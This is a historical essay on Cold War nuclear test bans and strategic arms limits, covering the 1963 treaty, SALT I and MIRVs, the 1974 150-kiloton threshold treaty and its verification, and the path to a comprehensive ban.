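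Without the treaty, the two governments would probably have resumed testing in the atmosphere while continuing underground. The Joint Chiefs wanted to test in every environment, and the Soviet Union had conducted 78 atmospheric tests in 1962 alone. If so, the treaty reduced the total number of tests as well as moving them underground.

A complete ban would have prevented the underground tests too, but Kennedy may not have been able to get one. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* says he recognized that he could not win ratification of one. The vote on the limited ban supports this. With 99 senators voting, a treaty needed 66 votes, so the limited ban would have failed if 15 of its supporters had changed sides. The Joint Chiefs backed the limited ban only because underground testing would continue, and they would very likely have opposed a treaty that stopped it.

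Neither superpower tested for almost three years during the moratorium, but this does not prove that a complete halt was possible, because the moratorium rested on separate announcements that either government could withdraw. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, and Fulbright told the Senate that the American laboratories had enlarged their staffs in the meantime. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later.

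Both sides were preparing to test again, so the moratorium probably would not have lasted much longer without a treaty. The evidence therefore suggests that the limited ban moved testing underground and reduced its total yield, and that the safeguards protected an underground programme that was already large.

### Fallout and venting

The treaty did much more for public health than for disarmament. The three original signatories stopped atmospheric testing. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government study from 2001 that linked the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and together conducted 69 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

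Underground tests could still release radioactive gas and dust through cracks in the ground, which is called *venting*. Smaller releases were common. According to the Department of Energy's list, 39 tests were held in Nevada and Alaska in 1965, including one with Britain, and 30 of them released some radioactivity. Most of these releases came partly or wholly from drilling back into the cavity after the explosion. In four cases, monitors detected radioactivity beyond the test site.

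Radioactive debris that crossed a border could break the treaty. The Soviet Union took "debris" to mean only particles, while the United States included gases. Their first dispute began on 15 January 1965, when the Soviet Union set off a 140-kiloton explosion only 178 metres below the surface to dig a reservoir. American monitors collected debris over the Far East, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who denied that anything had crossed the border.

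The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the later disputes. In April 1966 an American test called Pin Stripe sent a radioactive cloud toward the Midwest, and officials temporarily kept a herd of Nevada dairy cows from grazing. That October a Soviet test of about 1.2 megatons vented radioactive material. When American diplomats complained about both this test and a later one, Dobrynin asked them to stop raising such incidents, because opponents could use them to undermine the treaty.

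The worst American accident was Baneberry, in December 1970. Its cloud rose to 8,000 feet, and Canada detected radioactive particles on its side of the border. The United States stopped testing for six months and spent heavily on better containment. The Soviet Union made no comparable effort, and in 1971 an American official counted six Soviet ventings in the previous year.

The official, Holsey Handyside, told a British diplomat that both governments benefited from a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicize these incidents. He may have meant a shared habit rather than an explicit bargain. The United States still complained in private, partly to push the Soviet Union to contain its tests better and thereby limit opposition to "all nuclear testing". Newspaper coverage of American complaints had stopped after October 1967.

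### The loss of pressure for a complete ban

The treaty stopped most fallout, which had been the main reason the public cared about nuclear tests. Explosions deep under Nevada or Kazakhstan frightened far fewer people than radioactive material in milk had. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests "a routine event".

Handyside's concern about opposition to all testing suggests that the American government expected visible radioactivity to revive the movement for a complete ban. The Baneberry accident made the front pages and testing stopped for half a year, which supports his concern. But the tests then resumed, and Congress did not force the government to end them until after the Cold War.

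No American administration made a serious attempt at a complete ban until Jimmy Carter took office in 1977. Before then, the Soviet Union kept asking for one, and President Nixon accepted a limit on the yield of underground tests partly in response. Carter's attempt failed because of Cold War tensions and Pentagon doubts about giving up tests.

Kennedy had faced similar opposition when public concern about fallout was at its height, and that concern had not settled the dispute over inspections. So the loss of public pressure helps explain why governments waited so long to try again, but it does not show that they would have agreed on a complete ban if the fallout had continued.

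Supporters of the limited treaty also hoped that it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes argues that it did, because testing underground cost new nuclear states much more. In April 1964, however, American intelligence analysts judged that neither cost nor geology would deter a country that wanted to test underground, and that such a country's first device would probably work.

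## SALT I: frozen launchers and multiplying warheads

On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that became known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, froze the number of launchers each country could have for its long-range missiles but did not limit warheads. By 1979 the American stock of long-range warheads had grown by more than half, and the Soviet stock had roughly doubled.

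### What the agreement froze

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were based on land, mostly in underground silos. The text of the *Interim Agreement*, reprinted by the National Academies, bars both countries from starting to build new ICBM launchers at fixed sites after 1 July 1972, but lets them finish those under construction. The agreement doesn't give totals, but the Arms Control Association puts them at 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones.

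A protocol allowed the United States up to 710 missile tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. To exceed the starting levels of 656 and 740 tubes, each country had to retire one older launcher for each new tube, which for the United States meant giving up 54 old ICBM launchers, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). *SALT II*, a later chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, puts the American limit at 744 tubes, but the protocol sets it at 710.

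The table's last column shows the launchers the two governments declared to each other in June 1979, when they signed the next agreement.

| | Starting level, 1972 | Ceiling | Declared, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| American submarine tubes | 656 | 710 | 656 |
| Soviet ICBM silos | 1,618 | 1,618 | 1,398 |
| Soviet submarine tubes | 740 | 950 | 950 |

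The American starting levels described existing forces, while the Soviet levels included launchers under construction. In early 1974, Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that the Soviet Union still had 91 fewer ICBMs than its limit. American intelligence counted 42 Soviet missile submarines built or under construction, but the Soviet Union claimed 48, and Nixon accepted the higher number over his chief negotiator's objections. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) reports that Senator Henry Jackson disclosed three months later that the government had confirmed its own count. The Soviet Union therefore had room for about 20 more submarines, six of them because of a number the Americans believed was wrong.

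The Soviet Union filled all 950 tubes it was allowed and retired 220 silos, so its total of 2,348 launchers in 1979 was almost the same as its starting level. The United States did not treat the ceiling as a target, and never built any of the 54 extra tubes it was allowed.

The agreement explicitly allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles, and it did not cover bombers. The Americans had wanted to ban mobile ICBM launchers, but settled for announcing that they would consider such launchers inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

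### How MIRVs multiplied the warheads

A long-range missile's main engines burn for only a few minutes. If it carries one warhead, the warhead then separates and coasts through space to its target. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small steerable platform called a bus. The bus releases the warheads one at a time, adjusting its speed and direction before each release to aim at a separate target. The warheads land at nearly the same time. Some Soviet missiles already carried several warheads in 1972 but could not aim them separately, so the warheads came down in a line.

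Suppose a crew replaces a single-warhead missile in a silo with an American Minuteman III, which carries three warheads. The silo still counts as one launcher under the agreement, but it now threatens three targets. Time reported that half of America's land-based missiles would carry three warheads each by 1975. If each of the 1,054 silos started with one warhead, converting 527 of them would raise the total from 1,054 warheads to 2,108 without adding a launcher.

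The effect was greater at sea. American missile submarines had 16 launch tubes each, and many of their newer missiles carried 10 to 14 warheads. With 10 on every missile, one submarine carried 160 warheads but still counted as 16 launchers under the agreement.

Warhead totals depend on what one counts. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, deputy to Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger, explained the agreement in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. In the letter, which Kieninger (2016) cites in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Haig counted about 5,900 warheads for the permitted American missiles and 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's published estimates for that year, which included bombs and missiles carried by aircraft, were about 5,700 and 2,500. By the start of 1979 these estimates had risen to about 9,200 and 5,000. That June, 1,046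 of the 1,710 American launchers and 752 of the 2,348 Soviet ones held missiles with MIRVs.

MIRVs in silos also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries have 100 silos each, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. If every missile has one warhead, the attacker uses all 100 missiles to destroy 50 silos. If every missile has three, 67 missiles are enough to target all 100 silos, and the attacker keeps 33 in reserve. This growth in warheads counts against the agreement by the standard of arms control's founders.

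By that standard, much of the American growth did less harm than the Soviet growth. Most of the new American warheads were on submarines, which an enemy could not easily find, and the warheads were too weak and inaccurate to threaten silos. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Kissinger in 1974 that the Poseidon missile was "not a very good weapon" for this reason, according to the Department of Defense. The Soviet Union put most of its MIRVs on large land-based missiles, which were better suited to attacking silos once their accuracy improved.

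### The MIRV ban that Nixon did not want

The United States began its MIRV programme in January 1965 under President Johnson. Officials justified it partly as a response to Soviet missile defences, since enough warheads would overwhelm any such system. The State Department and Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, opposed the programme because they expected the Soviet Union to copy it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to speed it up. The first flight test took place in August 1968.

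Supporters of a ban on MIRVs had little time to get one before flight tests were complete. Satellites and radar could monitor the tests, so each country could check whether the other was keeping a promise not to test. Once testing was complete, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile held, so verifying a ban would have required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union refused to admit. By June 1969, the United States had tested seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more tests over the following year.

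That spring Gerard Smith, who led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would head the American delegation, proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing their launchers and banning MIRVs and missile defences. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, the SS-9s. Four hundred SS-9s would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American silo. Smith told Nixon and his advisers that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

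Two of Kissinger's aides came to favor the plan. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, accepted in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest but changed his mind by September. The Joint Chiefs objected that a pause in testing would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary. Kissinger warned Nixon that a pause would limit his options. Nixon hoped that better technology would make up for America's lost lead in the number of missiles, and he forbade Smith to offer the plan to the Soviet Union. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November, neither delegation raised MIRVs.

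Congress made the subject harder for Nixon to ignore when the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate halt to deploying offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Kieninger argues that the White House then designed an offer that would satisfy Congress but that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. In April 1970, the Americans proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any MIRVs, so the ban would have left it without a proven design, while the United States could have kept producing its own. The Soviet reply was just as one-sided, banning production and deployment without inspections but allowing testing.

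Kissinger's scientific advisers believed American intelligence could verify a ban without inspectors. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon that the American position "almost insures a new round of arms competition". That summer the United States finished its tests, and the Soviet Union would no longer consider a ban that covered only testing.

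The documents that Kieninger quotes leave little doubt that Nixon, Kissinger and the Pentagon wanted to keep MIRVs. They do not prove that a sincere offer would have succeeded, and Kieninger accepts that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to Smith's plan. William Van Cleave (1972), who had advised the American delegation for the Pentagon, blamed the Soviet side in his Senate testimony, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*. He recalled that the United States had offered limits on MIRVs in 1970 and that the Soviet Union had shown no interest. But he relied on Nixon's own published account and did not mention how the White House had drafted the offer.

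The American government knowingly left warheads out of the agreement. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that it had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he thought the United States had a significant advantage. He expected the United States to keep its lead in warheads for the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs, and according to the Pentagon's figures it did.

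Kissinger soon regretted the lack of a limit. In March 1973 he told a colleague that even if both sides had equally good MIRVs, the result would be "a first strike world again". That May he asked Brezhnev to forgo testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, and Brezhnev refused. Kissinger later admitted privately that the American stance was so cynical it embarrassed him. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs that summer, began deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force.

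### The weapons that Laird and the Joint Chiefs asked for

As in 1963, military leaders attached conditions to their support. Van Cleave told the Senate that Laird and the Joint Chiefs considered the agreements acceptable only if the government:

- pursued a vigorous research programme and modernized the weapons it was still allowed;
- paid for the B-1, a new bomber, and for a new missile submarine, later called Trident;
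- prepared for the possibility that the agreements would collapse.

Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon more bluntly, in a conversation transcribed by the State Department's Office of the Historian, that Laird would not back ratification without the decisions he wanted on the B-1 and Trident. Rogers also warned that Senator Fulbright planned to ask about the link. Laird could demand this because the White House needed him to defend the agreements in Congress.

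In early 1974, after SALT I, Nixon asked Congress for $1.3 billion for Trident, $500 million for the B-1 and $125 million for cruise missiles, according to Time. His administration now described new weapons as bargaining chips, the practice that Scoville criticized. It also argued that the country might need them even more if the talks failed, so it had a case for the spending whatever the outcome.

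Some weapons programmes did serve as bargaining chips. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, describe how Nixon and Kissinger used Safeguard, the American missile defence programme, to win limits on Soviet missiles, and accepted tight restrictions on it in the ABM Treaty. But they never traded Trident, the B-1 or the cruise missile for Soviet concessions. In April 1974 Kissinger privately considered giving up Trident or the B-1, but nothing came of it. President Carter later cancelled the B-1 without a Soviet concession in return, and his administration presented a large force of cruise missiles as a counterweight to Soviet ICBMs.

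Laird had already wanted Trident and the B-1, and the agreement gave him a chance to protect them, so his conditions do not show that it created all of these weapons. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) recommends that officials defending the agreements tell audiences, as a point in their favour, that the agreements affected none of America's current offensive programmes.

The cruise missile is the best candidate for a weapon that SALT produced. It was a small pilotless jet that could fly more than 2,000 miles at very low altitude and fit into a submarine's torpedo tube. The Interim Agreement counted only tubes for ballistic missiles, so the new weapon was outside the ceiling. Huisken found that the Pentagon, which usually debated new strategic weapons at length, proposed this one abruptly, within a month of the signing. Laird wanted to show the Soviet Union that the United States would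 match its buildup. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, worried that Soviet air defences might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads.

Huisken found neither rationale convincing, and saw clear evidence that officials also wanted a bargaining chip. The Soviet Union had apparently refused to discuss its naval cruise missiles during SALT I, and American officials concluded that it would keep refusing until the United States had something comparable to offer. But as the American military and European allies found more uses for the cruise missile, American negotiators had less freedom to give it up. By 1979 the United States had three versions in advanced development, and American officials revealed that the Soviet Union was testing one too. The negotiations probably did more than the launcher ceiling to start the American programme, because the Americans wanted something to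 trade in the next round.

### What the two countries would have built anyway

The American MIRV programme cannot have been a response to the 1972 ceiling. It was seven years old when Nixon signed the agreement, and the armed forces were already deploying MIRVed missiles. The United States had also stopped adding ICBM launchers by 1968, so the freeze halted no American construction and freed no money for warheads.

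The United States continued deploying MIRVs after the ABM Treaty, although the treaty arguably should have slowed the programme by limiting the Soviet defences that MIRVs were supposed to overwhelm. Before the treaty, the White House and the Pentagon had resisted a complete ban on missile defences, partly because it would have weakened the case for MIRVs.

The Soviet ceiling is harder to judge because the Soviet Union had been building quickly. According to Van Cleave, it had about as many ICBM launchers as the United States when the talks began in November 1969, and about 1,450 built or under construction by May 1971. A year later it had more than 1,600. Supporters of the agreement projected that without it the Soviet Union would build another 1,000 ICBMs over five years and enlarge its fleet of modern missile submarines to more than 90.

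Van Cleave disputed these projections. He pointed out that the Pentagon's own reports before the agreement had shown silo construction coming to a stop, and that Laird had predicted in early 1972 that future Soviet advances would "probably lie in qualitative improvements". He calculated that at the current rate of eight submarines a year, the Soviet fleet would reach between 66 and 69 by 1977, compared with the ceiling of 62. So even a critic's figures suggest that the agreement prevented a few submarines, while the official projection suggests that it prevented almost 30, along with up to 1,000 silos.

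Both sides had a motive to pick numbers that helped their case. The administration needed to show that the agreement had stopped a large threat, and Van Cleave was urging senators to be wary of the agreement. His case on silos was stronger, because the reports he cited came from the same Pentagon and were written before the administration needed to sell the agreement. The Soviet Union later retired silos and put better missiles in many of the rest, which also fits his forecast, although the ceiling left it few other choices.

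The Soviet Union was also developing MIRVs before the signing. American intelligence had detected the first signs of a programme in 1969, the year of Smith's warning about the SS-9s. Senator Jackson suggested in 1972 that replacing old missiles with new ones could absorb nearly all Soviet ICBM production. If he was right, Soviet factories would have stayed busy with or without new silos, and the freeze did little to limit missile production.

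The Pentagon's official history concludes that the agreement "exacerbated" the arms race, and Kieninger concludes that it spurred one. The timing of the programmes supports a weaker claim about warheads, that the agreement failed to stop an increase both countries had already planned. It may also have pushed some Soviet effort from launchers into better missiles. The main evidence that the agreement added weapons is the cruise missile and the political protection that Laird won for Trident and the B-1.

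### The charge that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority

Many American critics complained that the agreement gave too much to the Soviet Union. Its starting levels allowed 2,358 Soviet launchers and 1,710 American ones, a difference of almost 40 per cent. Van Cleave accepted that the Soviet lead already existed, but argued that approving it in Congress meant "codifying it as the law of the land". He thought other governments would notice and adjust their foreign policies. Hoeber (1972), in *SALT I*, also called codified Soviet superiority an unacceptable basis for American foreign policy, but recommended approval because rejecting the agreements would do diplomatic harm.

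The administration had anticipated this. In a conversation before the signing, transcribed by the Office of the Historian, one participant told Laird that the submarine limits must not invite "the charge that we got took". Marshall Wright, a White House official, warned Haig that most Americans would not accept the excuse that the Soviet Union had been building missiles while the United States had not, and would ask why the United States had no programme of its own.

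Comparing launchers alone was misleading. The United States had more warheads, more accurate missiles and about three times as many long-range bombers. But Soviet missiles had much more *throw weight*, the total weight a missile can send toward its targets. The Harvard professor Paul Doty joked to *Time* that hawks cited throw weight and doves cited warheads. A missile with more throw weight can carry more or larger warheads once its owner has MIRVs. The American lead in warheads could therefore shrink within the agreement, while the launcher limits preserved the Soviet lead.

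The Soviet Union also increased the throw weight of its permitted missiles. The agreement banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the parties never agreed on what "heavy" meant. They agreed that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent, without specifying which dimensions. Increasing only the diameter by 15 per cent raises the volume by 32 per cent, while increasing both diameter and depth by 15 per cent raises it by 52 per cent. The Americans later announced that they understood the maximum increase in a missile's volume to be about 32 per cent. By Huisken's figures, the new Soviet SS-19 had a volume of 100 cubic metres, about 45 per cent more than the 69 cubic metres of the SS-11 it replaced. The United States chose not to treat this as a violation because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American reading.

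The complaint about inequality helped the case for more American weapons. Van Cleave told senators that if they voted for the agreement, they should answer "Yes, but" and support new defence programmes in return. Some military leaders also worried that the country would not build everything it was allowed to. An officer interviewed for WGBH's *SALT I Negotiations* recalled asking whether the United States would "build what we were permitted to build", by which he meant a missile defence for Washington, which the country never built. Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, but added an amendment requiring future agreements to give the two countries equal levels of intercontinental forces.

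## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

On 3 July 1974, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had allowed underground tests of any size, and the new treaty still allowed any number below the limit. According to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators who favour disarmament, the two countries also promised to continue negotiating toward a complete ban and to keep their tests "to a minimum", which they did not define.

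### How the two governments chose the number

The Soviet Union had first proposed a complete ban, which the Americans refused. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* explains why both sides then turned to a threshold. They wanted something to sign at that summer's summit, and SALT II would not be ready. Nixon, weakened by Watergate, also wanted to show that he could still conduct foreign policy. A high threshold was easier to verify than a complete ban, and the American armed services and weapons laboratories were less likely to oppose it. Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the delegations wrote the treaty in five weeks and left the threshold for the leaders to decide.

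*National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974), issued in June, relayed Nixon's decision that the threshold must be at least 100 kilotons. By 20 June the Americans had provisionally settled on 150, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. Kissinger told that meeting that a threshold of 500 would be "essentially meaningless", because measurements could be wrong by a factor of up to two. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger saw little difference for the United States between 75 and 150 kilotons. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that people would see a very high threshold as no limit at all.

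In Moscow, Kissinger reported that the Americans had proposed 150 kilotons that morning, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Brezhnev accepted and called it "a big concession on our part". He also suggested aiming to agree on a complete ban in four or five years. Kissinger refused a deadline, and Nixon argued that naming a date would delay the ban until then.

William Hyland, who attended the summit as a State Department official, told a different story at an embassy reception in 1984. He said the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger had objected, and Kissinger and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko had then agreed on 200. In his account, Nixon surprised the Soviet leaders by proposing 150 at the summit, and Gromyko held out for 200 even after Brezhnev had agreed.

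Documents from the time contradict much of Hyland's account. The Americans had chosen 150 kilotons at least a week before the summit, and Gromyko did not object in the recorded conversation. The military's written position that June did not include the 600-kiloton figure. The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission asked for a limit at seismic magnitude 5.8, which in Nevada's rock would mean very roughly 200 kilotons, plus five larger tests a year for a limited time (DoD and AEC 1974). Hyland may have remembered an earlier stage of the argument, since the military did want to keep some large tests and Kissinger did oppose a very high threshold.

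### Where 150 kilotons stood

The limit was ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which the U.S. Department of Energy puts at 15 kilotons, but it was low enough to rule out many tests like those both countries had been conducting. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, including three of more than a megaton. If the Soviet Union tested at its usual rate of about 18 a year, these were roughly a quarter of its tests. He counts at least 13 American tests above the limit, but mistakenly includes one from 1971. The other 12 were about a tenth of American tests in those years.

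The United States could test only some of the warheads then in development at full power. Public estimates put the yield of the first Trident missile's warhead at about 100 kilotons, which was within the limit. The warhead for the Mark 12A, a new re-entry vehicle for the Minuteman III, was estimated at about 335 kilotons.

A large warhead explodes in two stages, so designers can do much of the work on it with smaller explosions, as *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) explains. In the first stage, the *primary*, chemical explosives squeeze a few kilograms of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction begins. The heat fuses a small amount of hydrogen gas in the core, which releases neutrons that boost the chain reaction. X-rays from the primary then compress and ignite the second stage, the *secondary*, which supplies most of the yield.

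The primary is the less reliable part. Von Hippel and his co-authors estimate that American primaries typically yield less than 15 kilotons, so the laboratories could test them at full strength. They could also test a secondary with some of its fuel removed or replaced, and calculate how the complete version would perform. American tests from 1980 to 1984 cluster between 5 and 15 kilotons, probably because many were tests of primaries. There is a second peak near the 150-kiloton limit because the laboratories designed some tests to fall just within it.

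Calculation was not a perfect substitute for a full-yield test. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) complains that the United States had to use older warhead designs for two new missiles, the MX and Trident II, because those were the only designs it had been able to test at full yield. Schlesinger had accepted this kind of drawback in 1974, when he told Nixon that arms agreements limit a country to "something other than the optimal".

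He had also said that better warheads no longer set the pace of weapons development, and that accuracy mattered more. Against a hardened target such as a missile silo, halving the distance by which a warhead misses helps about as much as multiplying its yield by eight. The treaty restricted yield by limiting tests, but it left countries free to improve accuracy, which was a more effective way to threaten silos.

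### The rush before March 1976

The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976. The American government wanted time to finish its larger tests. In his memorandum, Kissinger ordered a plan to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by January 1976, but the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to have until July.

At the meeting on 20 June, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled that the Soviet Union had rushed to finish its tests before the 1963 treaty took effect. Nixon said that the United States could speed up its own testing this time. Schlesinger replied that it planned to, and that the Atomic Energy Commission would concentrate on yields above the threshold. In March 1976, the last month before the limit took effect, the United States held a series of high-yield tests. Officials added two categories for reporting the tests'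 yields, 200 to 500 kilotons and 500 to 1,000 kilotons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

This is unusually direct evidence that a limit encouraged the activity it was about to forbid, because the officials planned the tests in response to the treaty before signing it. But the rush did not increase the total number of American tests. Excluding joint tests with Britain, there were 24 in 1973, 22 in both 1974 and 1975, and 20 in 1976. The treaty appears to have brought large tests forward and displaced smaller ones.

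American testing fell from an average of 23.8 tests a year between 1971 and 1975 to 16.5 between 1977 and 1988, again excluding British tests. The yield limit probably explains little of this decline, because testing had already fallen much further before 1974, from an average of about 45 tests a year in the late 1960s. The promise to keep tests to a minimum also seems to have had little effect. According to von Hippel and his co-authors, only about one American test a year between 1970 and 1985 served to investigate or correct faults in existing weapons. The main purpose of testing was to develop new weapons.

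### Too high, or too favourable to the Soviet Union

Many supporters of a complete ban thought 150 kilotons was too high to matter. They feared that a threshold written into a treaty would be hard to get rid of. Defenders of the limit replied that negotiators could lower it step by step until it disappeared. Brezhnev told Nixon that, to the public, refusing a complete ban meant the two countries were continuing the arms race.

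The critics also pointed out that seismologists could already identify much smaller explosions. In the Congressional Record for 1973, senators cited expert testimony that instruments could reliably distinguish explosions of a few kilotons from earthquakes. A high threshold was in one respect harder to verify than a complete ban, because monitors had to measure an explosion's size well enough to tell 140 kilotons from 160, instead of only establishing that a nuclear explosion had taken place.

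Conservative critics objected that the treaty preserved a Soviet lead. The Soviet Union had larger missiles and more experience with very powerful warheads, and the Heritage Foundation argued that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up. Before the signing, Schlesinger had similarly said that the limit helped the Soviet Union in purely military terms, because the Soviets could still work on the smaller warheads in which the Americans were ahead, while the Americans could not test in the range where the Soviet Union was strong.

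Kissinger thought the limit favoured the United States because it would make it harder for the Soviet Union to develop more powerful warheads for its larger missiles. Both arguments are plausible. The Soviet Union kept the high-yield warheads it had already tested, but the treaty restricted work on better ones. The Soviet Union had been conducting about twice as many large tests as the United States, so it had to change its testing more.

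### Why the yields were uncertain

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude, usually with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* × log<sub>10</sub>*Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The value of *a* depends on the rock around the explosion and on the rock through which the waves travel. The value of *b* is about 0.75. With that value, an error of only 0.23 in *a* doubles or halves the estimate, so a test of 150 kilotons can look like one of 75 or 300.

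The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada but not those of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. The rock at the Soviet site was harder and absorbed less of the blast, so a Soviet test produced a stronger seismic signal than an American test of the same size. A formula based on the Nevada tests would therefore overestimate Soviet yields. In 1977 the Carter administration introduced a correction that greatly reduced its estimates of Soviet yields.

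The Heritage Foundation regarded this as an attempt to hide violations. It reported that Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. The correction does not affect this comparison because the tests took place in the same area. If the later tests were legal, the earlier ones must have been below 75 kilotons. The foundation found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union would have used less than half of its allowance for almost three years.

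That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it assumes that the Soviet Union always wanted to test near the limit. British seismologists, whose method allowed more fully for the difference in rock, produced lower estimates of Soviet yields than the Americans. Ifft writes that experts eventually accepted the British figures as more accurate, and that it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

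The treaty called for both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of earlier tests when they ratified it, which would have reduced the uncertainty. But President Ford did not want a Senate debate during the 1976 election campaign, and President Carter gave priority to SALT II and a complete test ban. Both countries therefore said they would observe the limit, but did not have the information they needed to check it.

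### The 1987 proposal for a much lower limit

In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union accepted the same limit and allowed monitoring stations on its territory. The House dropped the provision in negotiations with the Senate but passed it again in May 1987. A Senate version also allowed a small number of tests of up to 15 kilotons.

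Von Hippel and his co-authors proposed a limit of one kiloton, with about one test a year of between 5 and 15 kilotons to check the reliability of existing primaries. Certifying even a modestly improved warhead usually took about ten tests, so developing a new type under the quota would be very slow. Small explosions would also be enough for most research on how equipment withstands a nuclear blast, because a one-kiloton test 40 metres away produces about the same intensity of radiation as a 150-kiloton test 500 metres away.

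They acknowledged that their proposal would still allow new kinds of weapon below one kiloton. It would also require very accurate measurements of small explosions, and they warned that inadequate monitoring could cause serious disputes.

The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban. A spokesman said in 1987 that American weapons had to be safe and effective, which required underground testing "as permitted by existing treaties". The administration was using the treaties to legitimize tests it considered necessary anyway, even though it had still not ratified the 1974 limit.

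### Whether the treaty delayed a complete ban

In 1986 President Reagan proposed to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, that they first improve the verification of the 1974 treaty and of a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, and then negotiate further limits that might eventually end testing. Gorbachev agreed. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site by placing a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. Instruments recorded how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the yield from that speed. The new rules allowed this method for tests above 50 kilotons and on-site inspections for those above 35.

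The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992, so the improved verification covered less than two years of American tests.

Reagan's sequence supports the view that the threshold became an obstacle to a complete ban, because the sequence put four years of work on measuring large explosions ahead of any agreement to end them. A memo to Kissinger hints at the same effect in the Ford administration. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (Lodal, 1975) lists as one option to continue with the threshold treaty and "forget CTB for now", meaning the comprehensive test ban.

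Other causes of the delay were probably more important. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that they opposed a complete ban in March 1977, when Carter was preparing to negotiate one. The weapons laboratories opposed it too. Carter's negotiators still drafted most of a treaty, which called for ten automatic seismic stations in the United States and ten in the Soviet Union, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any realistic chance of agreement. They got that far within six years of the threshold treaty, which suggests that the earlier treaty had not ruled out a complete ban. But the threshold treaty gave Reagan, who did not want a complete ban, a respectable reason to wait.

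The threshold treaty contributed only modestly to the methods for verifying a complete ban. The cable measured the yield of an explosion announced in advance, which is little help in finding a secret one. The seismic stations were more relevant, but Carter's negotiators had already planned some, and in 1986 a private American group had set up three around the main Soviet test site. The treaty contributed more by accustoming both governments to having foreign scientists on their test sites.

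### From 150 kilotons to zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", whatever its yield, but doesn't define a nuclear explosion. Carter's negotiators had also put off defining the term, although laboratories could already produce nuclear explosions equivalent to a few pounds of TNT. During the 1958–61 moratorium, American scientists had used devices containing so little nuclear material that they released less energy than a kilogram of TNT to investigate safety problems.

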